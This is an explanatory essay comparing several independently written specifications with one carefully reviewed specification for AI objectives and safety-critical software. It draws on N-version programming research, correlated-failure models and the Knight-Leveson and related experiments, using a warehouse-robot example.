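# Several independent specifications or one carefully reviewed specification: which prevents more errors for the same effort

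## The two ways to spend a specification budget

A specification is a written statement, in prose, logic or code, of what a system must and must not do. Programmers build the software for railway signals, reactor shutdown systems and aircraft flight controls to match a specification. An objective is a specification that an AI system tries to satisfy directly, through learning or planning. It may be a reward function, which scores what the system does, or a formula in temporal logic, which is true or false of a whole sequence of events.

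Two kinds of error can make such a system go wrong. In an implementation error, the program does not match the specification. For example, the specification demands a stop at a red signal and the program drives on. In an authoring error, the program may match the specification perfectly, but the specification does not match what the people who commissioned it wanted. Testers who check a program against its specification can find implementation errors but not authoring errors, because they are checking against the faulty text. An objective carries more risk of authoring errors than an ordinary specification, since there is no programmer to turn the text into behaviour, who might question an odd sentence. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen et al., 2022), a study of how people misunderstand temporal logic, points out that a tool will blindly apply whatever property its user wrote, even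 if the user wanted a different one.

Suppose a team has a fixed number of hours to get a specification right. It can have several people write the specification separately and then compare the results, or it can have one person write it and spend the remaining hours on review. Engineers in software fault tolerance, the study of how software can keep working despite its own faults, have argued over the same choice for programs since the 1980s, often under the heading "N versions or one good version".

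### A warehouse robot and one disputed clause

A warehouse robot that carries parcels might have an objective with ten clauses. Three require it to recharge before its battery is low, never enter an aisle that a person occupies, and eventually deliver each parcel. The other seven cover speed near people, right of way between robots, fragile goods, fire exits, loss of network contact, urgent orders, and where to park when idle.

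Roboticists often write such clauses in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for describing how a sequence of states unfolds. Four symbols are enough here. The formula ¬x means x is false, G(x) means x always holds, and F(x) means x holds at least once. The formula x U y, read "x until y", means y eventually holds and x holds until then.

Two people now write the clause on recharging without talking to each other:

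- Author A: "The robot shall visit the charger before its battery becomes low." As a formula: (¬low) U charging.
- Author B: "The robot shall recharge often enough that its battery is never low." As a formula: G(¬low).

Both sentences sound like the same instruction. The following run separates them.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 and ever after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | carries a parcel | stands on the charger | carries a parcel | stands still in an aisle |
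| Battery low? | no | no | no | yes |

This run satisfies Author A's formula because the robot reached the charger at step 2, the battery was not low before that, and the formula places no condition on later steps. It violates Author B's formula because the battery is low at step 4. The warehouse manager wanted what B wrote, so A has made an authoring error, and a planner that follows A's formula exactly may strand the robot on its second trip. A run can also satisfy B's formula and violate A's. This happens if the robot parks for good with its battery half full and never visits the charger, since "until" requires that the charging eventually happens.

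Both authors used ordinary patterns. The pattern library in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) includes them as "avoid" and "avoid until", and A picked the wrong one. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar case. A robot has to visit the kitchen and then the office, and an expert writes F(kitchen ∧ F(office)), where ∧ means "and". The formula still permits the robot to enter the office first, provided that it goes back there after the kitchen. If the office must stay unvisited until the robot has visited the kitchen, the author has to add (¬office) U kitchen. Menghi and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The prose may be ambiguous, as most of the real mission requirements they collected were, and the author may mistranslate it into logic even when it is clear.

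Both people and language models are prone to errors at that step. In Greenman and colleagues' surveys of students and researchers with prior exposure to LTL, translating English into LTL produced more errors than the other tasks. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) classifies the errors in formulas that large language models produced. In the largest class, with 32 errors, the formula omits part of the requirement. Another 23 are of Author A's type, where the formula can be true of a run that breaks the requirement.

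### N-version programming and the text it takes for granted

In 1834, when "computer" meant a person who did calculations, Dionysius Lardner recommended catching mistakes by having "separate and independent computers" carry out the same calculation. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, quotes him as a forerunner of the research that began at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1975. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen published the method in 1977 and called it N-version programming.

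A coordinating team writes one specification, which should define what the program must do but leave open how it does it. Two or more teams then each write a complete program from it. The teams are not allowed to talk to each other. They send questions in writing to the coordinators, who reply either to the team that asked or to all the teams. In operation, the finished programs, called versions, all receive the same inputs, and a supervising program compares their outputs at agreed points and looks for a consensus. With three versions, the usual rule is a 2-out-of-3 vote, which takes the answer that at least two of them give.

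A disagreement between two versions doesn't show which one is right, so the designers need a safe state to fall back on. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions two such systems already in service in the 1980s. The slat and flap control on the Airbus A310 disconnected itself if its two programs differed for too long, and the Swedish railways switched signals around Gothenburg to red when the programs disagreed.

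Chen and Avizienis based their case on the conjecture that programmers who work separately will seldom put the same fault into two versions. Later experiments found that separate teams share errors more often than they would by chance. For objectives, a more basic limit is that N-version programming multiplies the programs but keeps a single specification, which Avizienis himself described as the "hard core" of the approach. A gap or ambiguity in that specification pushes even teams that never met towards related faults. For example, three excellent teams given Author A's clause may all write programs that let the battery run flat on the second trip.

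In early experiments, many program faults came from the specification. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes a reactor-trip experiment known as KFK, in which 12 of the 104 faults found were specification faults. Acceptance testing removed most of the programmers' own faults but few of the specification faults, which made up 10 of the 18 that remained. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland each built a simple reactor protection system. Every fault the project found by running the three programs against each other came from an omission or ambiguity in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one version, because the programmers had read the text differently, and two appeared in two versions. Comparing programs can therefore expose an unclear specification by accident. It is much less effective against a clear specification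 of the wrong thing, and Bishop warns that heavy reliance on software diversity may end in "high conformity to the wrong specification".

### Four options

The natural response is to apply the redundancy one step earlier and have several people each write the specification independently. From here on, "version" means either a program or a specification written this way. The team has four main options, and the table gives an illustrative split of a 120-hour budget for each.

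| Option | Who does the work | Possible split of 120 hours | What the robot receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One author with review | One author, then reviewers who go through the text together | 60 writing, 60 review and repair | One text |
| Several authors with a vote | Three authors who do not confer | 36 for each author, 12 to build the vote | Three texts and a voting rule |
| Several authors with reconciliation | Three authors who do not confer, then someone who settles their differences | 28 for each author, 36 comparison and repair | One text |
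| One text with separate reviewers | One author, then three reviewers who do not see each other's findings | 60 writing, 16 for each reviewer, 12 repair | One text |

Reconciliation means finding where the versions disagree and deciding which of them, if any, is right. A vote, by contrast, can overrule a correct minority. Suppose a third author joins A and B and writes the recharging clause as A did. In a 2-out-of-3 vote on the run in the table above, two formulas accept the run and one rejects it, so the robot may go ahead even though B's clause is correct. Under reconciliation, one dissenting author is enough for somebody to ask the warehouse manager about the clause. This takes the manager's time, and the person who settles the matter may decide wrongly. If all three authors write A's formula, neither method detects the error. Separate reviewers also work independently so that one may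 notice what another missed, but they all start from one author's wording.

Researchers were already reconciling specifications in the first decade of N-version programming. Knight and Leveson describe how Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two independent specifications written in a formal language, checked mathematically whether they were consistent, and repaired the faults before anyone wrote a program. Kelly and Avizienis also used several specifications, in three different languages, but the same person wrote all of them. Knight and Leveson call their independence "syntactic only", and an author who misunderstood the recharging rule would probably misunderstand it in all three languages. By 1990 Avizienis proposed that two specifications, written independently in two formal languages and tested by comparison, could become more dependable than those produced by existing methods.

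Keeping people apart can also make errors harder to catch. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 airliner because the scheme would have restricted conversation between software engineers and system engineers, which Boeing regarded as an important defence against errors in the requirements. An author who may not discuss the battery clause with colleagues loses a chance to find out that "before" has two readings.

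### Why the hours must be equal

To rank the options one needs a measure of the result and a measure of the cost. For the result, Littlewood and colleagues supply a convenient model. They picture all the situations that a program might face, each with a probability of coming up in use, and add up the probabilities of those that the program handles wrongly. For the warehouse objective a situation, or case, is a whole run of events like the one in the table. If Q(x) is the probability of case x, the error probability of a text is

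p = Σ Q(x), summed over the cases x that the text judges wrongly.

An error in the recharging clause affects nearly every working day and adds a lot to p. An error in the fire exit clause may add almost nothing to p yet matter most, so a team that cares about rare disasters also has to weight the cases by harm. Nobody will ever know Q in full. The formula only defines "fewer errors" so that all four options are judged by the same standard.

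A fair test gives both options the same total hours, including review, comparison and repair. Comparing the majority vote of three versions with one of the three does not equalise effort. According to the work logs that Knight and Leveson collected from the student programmers in their experiment, a student spent on average 5.4 hours reading the specification, 15.7 designing and writing the program, and 26.6 debugging it, about 48 hours in all. Three versions therefore took about 143 hours. If the three together fail less often than one 48-hour program, part of the gain may come from redundancy and part from tripling the hours, and the comparison cannot separate the two. A fair comparison would be with a single program, or a single specification, on which somebody has spent all 143 hours. Bishop makes the same objection when he notes that a single version could also benefit if it received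 the same resources for testing and analysis.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois course slides that draws on the computer scientist Lui Sha, postulates that all budgets are finite, so a team that wants n versions must divide its effort n ways. Each version then gets less care than a single specification would have, though how much worse that makes it is a separate question.

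The cost of n versions can differ from n times the cost of one. Littlewood and colleagues note that coding repeats in full for every version, but running the versions against each other may make verification cheaper, and coordination adds an expense that a lone author doesn't have. For specifications, the repeated work includes learning the job, since each of three authors has to find out separately how the warehouse treats a half-charged robot. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes that N independent versions used to cost around N times as much as one, and that people have begun to experiment with many versions now that language models have cut the cost of writing programs. If drafts are nearly free, most of the cost of reconciliation is the human hours spent on disagreements, and a comparison that omits those hours will greatly understate the cost of the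 extra versions.

Engineers have disagreed about the same question for programs, even when comparing equal effort. Hatton argued in 1997 that several versions of ordinary quality would be more reliable than one state-of-the-art version that took the same effort. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) found his argument untrustworthy as a general rule, because it depends on how strongly the versions' failures are correlated, which a team can seldom know in advance. In a 2001 review, they reported that multiple-version systems had been more reliable on average than single versions in every controlled experiment they knew of. They also found too little public data to tell whether industrial multiple-version systems were more reliable than the same effort could have made them by other means.

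## Why authors who never meet make the same errors

Keeping authors apart can stop them from copying each other's mistakes, but they will still find the same sentences hard. Early writers on diverse software tended to overlook this. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, remarks that builders spoke of developing versions "independently" so that they would fail "independently", as if separate work guaranteed separate failures. A project can arrange separate work, but failures are statistically independent only if, when one version is wrong on a case, the other is no more likely than usual to be wrong on it too.

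Eckhardt and Lee proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) that even programs developed completely separately will normally not fail independently. The same mathematics applies to specifications.

### Some cases are harder than others

The model makes two random draws. One picks a version from the population of all versions that people might write for the job. This draw represents a manager's uncertainty about what an unknown author will write. The other picks a case x with probability Q(x), the chance that x comes up in use.

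The difficulty function θ(x) is the proportion of authors in the population who would get case x wrong. If θ(x) = 0.3, three in ten would misjudge it. Any finished version is either right or wrong on that case, and stays so. The probability comes from not knowing which author will be chosen.

Write E[θ] for the average of θ over all cases, weighted by Q. One randomly chosen version is then wrong with probability

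p = E[θ] = Σ Q(x) θ(x).

Now take two authors who never confer. On a given case x each is wrong with probability θ(x), and since neither influences the other, both are wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the cases gives E[θ²]. The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, and equals E[θ²] − E[θ]². Therefore

P(both wrong) = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The term E[θ]² is the answer one gets by multiplying the two error probabilities together, as for two dice. A variance is never negative, so the true figure is never lower than that product, and it equals the product only if every case that can come up is equally hard. Dividing by E[θ] gives the chance that the second version fails once the first has failed:

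P(second wrong | first wrong) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

An error by the first author is evidence that the case is hard, so the second author is more likely to get it wrong too. Littlewood gives the example of flight control software, where the inputs during a landing in severe wind shear are harder to program for than those in level flight. If one program mishandles an input, that input probably came from a situation like the landing.

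Eckhardt and Lee show the same effect with two coins. Under one condition each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If chance picks the condition, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability ½(0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. They also warn that rare errors are not necessarily independent. Versions that almost never fail can be strongly dependent if their few failures occur on the same cases, whereas versions that fail on three cases in ten fail independently if all cases are equally hard.

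### Five cases and four programs

Littlewood and colleagues work through an invented example with only four possible programs. A team would write program 1 with probability 0.1, program 2 with 0.2, program 3 with 0.4 and program 4 with 0.3. The difficulty of a case is the total probability of the programs that fail on it.

| Case | Probability in use, Q(x) | Programs that fail | Difficulty, θ(x) |
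|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.99 | none | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1 |
| x₃ | 0.004 | 2, 3 | 0.6 |
| x₄ | 0.0045 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.7 |
| x₅ | 0.0005 | 4 | 0.3 |

Multiplying the second column by the fourth and adding up the results gives an error probability of 0.0058 for one version. Using θ² instead of θ gives 0.0037 for two versions failing together. If the versions failed independently, that probability would be 0.0058², or about 0.000034. A second version therefore cuts the failure probability by about a third, rather than by a factor of about 170. Almost all of the difference comes from x₃ and x₄, which most teams get wrong. If one version fails on a case, the other fails on the same case with probability 0.0037 / 0.0058, or 64%.

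These figures are for a pair in which one correct version is enough, such as two shutdown channels that can each stop a reactor. A 2-out-of-3 vote needs two correct versions. It fails on case x with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which is smaller than θ when θ is below one half and larger when θ is above it. In this example, the vote is slightly more likely to fail than a single version (0.0063 against 0.0058), because the majority of authors is usually wrong on the two hard cases.

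Eckhardt and Lee prove that if no more than half of programmers fail on any input, a majority vote is on average no worse than one version. If more than half fail on some inputs, adding versions can make the system less reliable. In one of their examples, the system is most reliable with seven versions. In another, 60% of programmers fail on a small set of inputs and nobody fails elsewhere, so every increase in the number of versions raises the failure probability. They think this last pattern highly unlikely. In a milder example, all programmers handle about 99% of inputs correctly, and at most one in ten fails on any other input. Reducing the failure probability below one in a billion still takes seventeen versions, compared with five if versions failed independently.

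### The warehouse clauses

The same calculation applies to the warehouse robot. Suppose three kinds of run cause trouble, each because of one clause in the specification. The probabilities and difficulties below are invented for illustration.

| Kind of run | Q(x) | θ(x) | One author wrong, Qθ | Two authors wrong, Qθ² | Three authors wrong, Qθ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual happens | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
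| Robot charges once, then runs flat on a later trip | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.0200 | 0.0080 | 0.00320 |
| A person walks into an aisle where the robot already is | 0.03 | 0.2 | 0.0060 | 0.0012 | 0.00024 |
| Robot loses network contact while carrying a parcel | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| All runs | 1 | | 0.0280 | 0.0094 | 0.00346 |

A single author misjudges 2.8% of runs. Two authors both misjudge 0.94% of runs, twelve times the 0.078% expected if their errors were independent. The recharging clause accounts for 71% of a single author's errors and 85% of the errors that two authors share, because squaring θ, the chance that an author misjudges a given case, gives more weight to the hardest case.

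With three authors, a 2-out-of-3 vote is wrong on 2.1% of runs, so tripling the number of authors removes only a quarter of the errors. Reconciliation does better if whoever settles the disagreements does so correctly, because the only errors left are on the 0.35% of runs that all three authors misjudge.

Going by the table, asking the manager about the recharging clause could also prevent more errors than adding authors, with less effort. If one conversation lowered the clause's difficulty from 0.4 to 0.05, a single author's error probability would fall from 2.8% to about 1.1%, half the figure for a vote among three authors who never had the conversation. Errors common to two authors would fall proportionally more, from 0.94% to 0.15%.

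### Two methods instead of two authors

In these sums every author comes from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* by letting a manager make authors work differently, for example in different languages or with different ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B. On a given case the two authors fail together with probability θ_A(x) θ_B(x), and averaging over cases gives

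P(both wrong) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard under method A tend to be hard under method B. It can be negative if each method works best on the cases where the other works worst, and the pair then does even better than it would if failures were independent. If the two methods are identical, the covariance equals the variance.

Suppose the table is for method A, and authors who use method B list things that could go wrong and write a rule for each. A stranded robot is an obvious thing to list, so their difficulty on the recharging runs is only 0.1. Their difficulty is 0.3 on the runs with a person in the aisle and 0.7 on those with a loss of network contact, which few of them think to list. Method B's average error probability is 2.8%, the same as A's. The probability that two authors both misjudge a run is 0.52% if they use different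 methods, 0.94% if both use A, and 1.30% if both use B.

Mixing helps here because E[θ_A θ_B] can never exceed the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²], since (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative. So if two A authors are as good as two B authors, a mixed pair is at least as good as either pair. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, credits the first form of this result to Lorenzo Strigini. Littlewood and colleagues report a similar rule for larger groups in which one correct version is enough. With five versions and three equally good methods, for example, two A, two B and one C are better than three A, one B and one C.

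Even so, the mixed warehouse pair is nearly seven times worse than independence predicts. Both methods handle the ordinary 90% of runs without error, so an error by the A author still means the run is in the unusual 10%, where the B author is also at risk. When most cases are easy for everybody, the covariance is negative only if the two methods fail on almost entirely separate cases. Littlewood and Miller computed a positive correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one from an experiment with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call that experiment "rather a contrived one".

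Programmers who use different tools may still use the same method. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's original specification, for a missile-launch decision, to AI coding agents from five systems, writing in three programming languages. They ran the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs mishandled two of the fifteen launch conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This error appeared in all three languages and in programs by several agents. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs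 in different languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Littlewood and colleagues mention that a 2-out-of-3 system built with three methods can be less reliable than one built with a single method, even if all the methods are equally good. Suppose every author who uses method A gets the recharging and aisle clauses wrong, every B author the aisle and network clauses, and every C author the recharging and network clauses. Each author makes two errors. In a vote among three A authors, both errors survive. In a vote among one of each, two authors get each clause wrong, so all three clauses come out wrong. Under reconciliation the mixed group does better, because for each clause, one author disagrees with the other two and is right.

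The quality of each method also matters. If hurried B authors have difficulties of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 on the three kinds of run, they still do better than the A authors on recharging, but both authors in a mixed pair misjudge the same run with probability 1.00%, which is worse than the 0.94% for two A authors. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that two mediocre methods that fail on different cases may do better than a pair drawn from the two best methods.

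### A single number for shared error

A whole function θ(x) is awkward to use in planning, so engineers often summarise dependence in one number, the shared fraction β. They split one version's error probability p into a part βp, which strikes all the versions at once, and a part (1 − β)p, which strikes each version separately. For small p this gives

- two versions both wrong: βp + [(1 − β)p]²
- 2-out-of-3 vote wrong: βp + 3[(1 − β)p]².

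As p falls, the squared terms soon become negligible, and adding more versions cannot bring the error below βp. If β is large enough, hiring extra authors therefore wastes money.

Most of the experience with β comes from hardware. Littlewood cites a 1981 study by Bourne and colleagues, who had some data for β between 0.07 and 0.4. They considered a 2-out-of-3 system that must fail less than once in a thousand demands. If components failed independently, each could have a failure probability of 0.018, but with realistic shared failures, each needed a probability below 0.005. By the formula above, that corresponds to a β of about 0.19.

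In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) divide the average failure probability of single programs by that of pairs, and call the result R. Its inverse, 1/R, is the chance that the second program fails when the first has failed, which is close to β when failures are rare. R is about 1.6 in the five-case example and 3.0 in the warehouse table. From their own study of thousands of programs by 14 language models, they conclude that language models do not remove the problem of correlated failure, and that the gain from pairing depends on the specification, the programming language and the generation settings.

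Eckhardt and Lee doubted that any single coefficient could do this job, since the chance of a joint error varies with the input. The warehouse figures support this. β is 0.32 when fitted to the probability that two authors are wrong together, 0.12 when fitted to the probability that all three are wrong, and 0.75 when fitted to the result of the 2-out-of-3 vote. The formulas assume that every author makes a shared error, but when 40% of authors misread a clause, two out of three will often misread it. A planner who applied the 0.32 from pairs to a vote would expect an error probability of 1.0%, about half the true 2.1%. Any quoted β should therefore come with the number of versions and the rule for combining them.

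β may also change as the versions improve. Littlewood describes two possibilities. Improving each version may remove shared faults as readily as separate ones, which would leave β unchanged. Or shared faults may differ in kind and survive that work, so that they make up a growing share of the faults that remain. He knew of little hard evidence for either. In the warehouse example, the effect on β depends on which clauses get the extra care. If authors perfect the aisle and network clauses and leave recharging alone, the pair value of β rises from 0.32 to 0.39. If the manager explains the recharging clause instead, it falls to 0.14.

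### What the models leave open

These probabilities are averages over the authors a manager might have hired, and a particular pair can be far from the average. In the five-case example, 42% of pairs never fail together, because one team writes program 4 and the other does not. In another 36% of pairs, both teams write program 2 or 3, and the pair fails with probability 0.0085, which is worse than the average single version. Littlewood and colleagues add that the average may understate the value of diversity for a buyer who mainly fears a very bad result. In their hypothetical example, a second version only halves the average failure probability, but it lowers the upper limit that a buyer can count on with 99% confidence by a factor of ten.

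The basic model also assumes that only the difficulty of the case connects the authors. Salako extends it to teams that share an influence, such as a common source of information. Suppose all the authors ask the same supervisor about recharging, and the supervisor's answer misleads 80% of them half the time and nobody the rest of the time. The average difficulty is still 0.4, but the probability that two authors are both wrong on a recharging run is now ½ × 0.8² = 0.32, twice the 0.16 in the basic model.

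The largest practical obstacle is that a team cannot normally measure θ for a new task, because it would need many separately written versions and is paying for only two or three. Three authors will all get a clause of difficulty 0.2 right about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), so their agreement is weak evidence that the clause is easy. Littlewood contrasts this with hardware, where engineers can collect failure records from many copies of a pump. For software, researchers have come closest to this with programming competitions. Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written to one specification. Language models now make large samples easy to produce, and Almeida and colleagues requested up to 2,000 programs from each model. Both groups could mark every program right or wrong because they already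 knew the correct outputs. A team writing a specification has no such answer key, since it is still trying to write down the correct verdicts.

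## How much reliability extra versions bought in experiments

Researchers who experiment on programs can compile a set of correct answers and count how often one version fails and how often a vote among three fails. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known count in 1985 and 1986. They were testing whether versions fail independently, but their data also show how much voting helps when failures are not independent.

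### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson describe giving one specification to 27 graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities, in Virginia and California. Working alone, each student wrote a program that reads a set of radar points, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch a missile. The students tested their own programs, and each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 inputs. Every program got a different 200, because a common set might have filtered out mistakes that several students shared. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs that followed a usage profile from Boeing. They compared 241 output bits with those of a reference program and counted even one wrong bit as a failure.

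Most of the programs were good. Six never failed, the average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and the worst on 0.9%.

For the independence test, Knight and Leveson took each program's own failure rate pᵢ as given. If the programs failed independently, the probabilities that none, exactly one, and at least two of them fail on an input would be

P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ), P₁ = Σ pᵢ Π(1 − pⱼ) over all j other than i, and Pₘ = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

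If the programs failed independently, at least two would be expected to fail together on 1,000,000 × Pₘ of the million inputs, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of that number. Shape of Code recomputed the expected count as 127 and gives the actual count as 1,255. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.6 would be enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Knight and Leveson rejected it, but stressed that their conclusion applied only to this one problem.

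Voting still helped substantially, although dependence between failures removed most of the theoretical benefit. The average 2-out-of-3 system failed on 0.004% of inputs, about seventeen times less often than the average program. If failures had been independent, the rate would have been at most 3 × 0.0007², or 0.00015%, a nearly 500-fold improvement.

Some of that dependence may come from the problem rather than the people who worked on it. Bishop notes that the launch specification combines many conditions with a logical OR, which is true if any condition is true. A mistake in one condition therefore affects the output only when all the others are false. Suppose the others are all false with probability q, and two programs get the condition wrong with probabilities a and b, independently of each other. The programs then fail with probabilities qa and qb, and fail together with probability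 qab. Independent failures would coincide with probability q²ab, so joint failures are 1/q times as frequent as independence predicts, or fifty times if q is 0.02. Bishop thinks factors of ten to a hundred are possible in the launch problem, which may make it something of a worst case. An objective made of clauses has the same structure. A run satisfies the warehouse objective only if it satisfies all ten clauses, so a clause that wrongly accepts a run does harm only when the other nine accept it too.

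### The dispute with Avizienis's group

Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, objected that Knight and Leveson had studied a casual classroom exercise rather than N-version programming. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied point by point nearly five years after their first paper.

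Several of the charges concerned quality. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few and complained that the students had followed no required development standard. Knight and Leveson answered that the acceptance test was only a screen, applied before the students became unavailable, and that their programs failed less often than those in the published experiments from Avizienis's own university. In Kelly's experiment with 18 programs, the average program failed on 27% of the test cases and the average three-version system on 20%. Knight and Leveson conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult cases on purpose.

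The critics preferred a later experiment in which six teams at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Its specification was 64 pages long, compared with 6 for the launch problem, and Avizienis and Lyu argued that a bigger task leaves more room for diversity. Knight and Leveson replied that much of the extra length consisted of algorithms and prescribed intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. They had deliberately kept such guidance out of their own specification.

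The most important exchange was about what to count. Avizienis and Lyu reported that the UCLA teams had removed 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them, and took this as evidence that similar errors are rare under a good process. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, as many did in the launch programs. The UCLA group published no failure rates, so readers couldn't tell from its papers whether the versions failed independently. Testers and inspectors found 11 more faults after acceptance, again with one identical pair, so the proportion of faults that belonged to a pair rose from 2 in 82 to 2 in 11. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that testing may remove separate faults more readily than shared ones.

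Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. He held that a three-version system fails only if two versions give the same wrong answer, whereas Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever two versions were wrong, even in different ways. They replied that by his definition a program that always aborted would be perfectly reliable. This is a good reply for an aircraft, which has to keep flying, but a weaker one for specifications that a team compares at a desk. If two specifications are wrong in different ways, they will still disagree, and the team only has to discuss the difference.

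The reply makes a convincing case that the programs did not fail independently. Some of the students lived 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, yet all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that correlated with those of a student who had none. Researchers who analysed a separate set of programs for NASA, including Kelly, also rejected independence, although the programming teams had used a method close to UCLA's. The reply does not rule out that a better process affects shared faults. Knight and Leveson said that nobody had yet run the controlled comparison that could show such an effect.

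They opposed relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion flight hours that regulators expect of critical aircraft systems. They did not oppose the method in general, though it would not have been their first choice. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption for such extreme reliability.

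### Why one vote gained fourfold and another thirteenfold

In 1985 NASA had 20 two-person teams of graduate students at four universities each write a program for an aircraft's navigation system that estimates acceleration from eight sensors and detects sensor failures. According to Bishop, an average triple of these programs failed only four times less often than a single version. He also reviews a later experiment by the University of Iowa and the avionics company Rockwell, in which separate teams programmed a flight controller. The average triple did about thirteen times better than one version, or 58 times better if the voting system could also correct a failed version's internal data.

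The fault counts explain much of the gap. Except for the last two rows, the table follows Bishop's figures.

| | Knight and Leveson | NASA | Iowa/Rockwell, after first acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 | 12 |
| Faults per 1,000 lines | about 3 | about 1 | about 0.5 |
| Programs without a known fault | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Similar faults during development | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Most programs with the same fault | 4 | 5 | 2 |
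| Triples in which that fault has a majority | 4.9% | 14.0% | 4.5% |
| Gain from a 2-out-of-3 vote | about 17 | about 4 | about 13 |

A vote among three programs cannot mask a fault that at least two of them share. If s of n programs contain the same fault, this happens in C(s,2)(n − s) + C(s,3) of the C(n,3) possible triples, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. For NASA that is 160 of 1,140 triples, and for Iowa/Rockwell 10 of 220. The average NASA program had fewer faults than the average launch program, but voting improved reliability much less for NASA because its most widespread fault was in a quarter of the programs.

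Many of the NASA faults came from misunderstanding the specification, whose first edition was faulty. Each team sent about 150 questions, which overloaded the coordinators. The Iowa/Rockwell teams asked about 11 each, and their coordinators sent every correction to all the teams and checked that each had acted on it. Their testers found no specification faults after acceptance. Avizienis's group is probably right that a clearer text and a stricter procedure for corrections reduced shared faults, but both would also help a single team.

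Different mistakes also made some of NASA's programs fail together. Two programs had different faults in the code that detects broken sensors, but both faults tended to cause failures when a sensor changed status, so the programs failed in the same bursts. The average also hides large differences between triples. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of triples masked every failure, while one in ten reduced failures by a fifth or less. A buyer with three versions cannot tell which kind of triple it has without correct outputs to check them against.

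Estimates of the NASA gain vary. Knight and Leveson's rounded figures, 0.6% for one version and 0.02% for three, imply a thirtyfold improvement. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, estimate an 80- to 330-fold gain. They repeated the NASA task in 2002 with 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong and a corrected specification, and reported a 900- to 20,000-fold gain for their own programs. These figures seem too high, because they divided the 57 joint failures they observed by the 5,984 possible triples, as if each failing pair belonged to only one triple. Each pair belongs to 32 triples, since any of the other 32 programs can be the third. With that correction, the average three-version vote in Hong Kong fails on about 0.3 of 100,000 inputs, against 139 for one version. The gain is then about 460-fold, still by far the largest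 in any of these experiments. The NASA estimate appears to use the same calculation, so Bishop's fourfold figure is safer.

Voting could add little reliability to the Hong Kong programs, because 30 of the 34 passed all 100,000 operational tests. One badly written program was involved in every joint failure. Overall, the programs failed together about as often as chance predicts. Multiplying the failure rates gives 63 joint failures, close to the 57 observed. But this apparent independence is an average over very few programs. One pair failed together 25 times when chance predicts 8, and another pair never did when chance predicts 17.

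The Hong Kong teams had shared many errors earlier in development. Thirteen of the 34 set the display mode wrongly in the easiest part of the task, which Cai and colleagues suggest programmers overlooked because it seemed simple. Four teams forgot to cut the sensor readings to 12 bits, the same mistake eleven of NASA's teams had made 17 years earlier. Most of these faults were gone before the operational test, after 1,200 acceptance tests that compared the programs' output with correct answers.

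### Coding agents repeat the launch experiment

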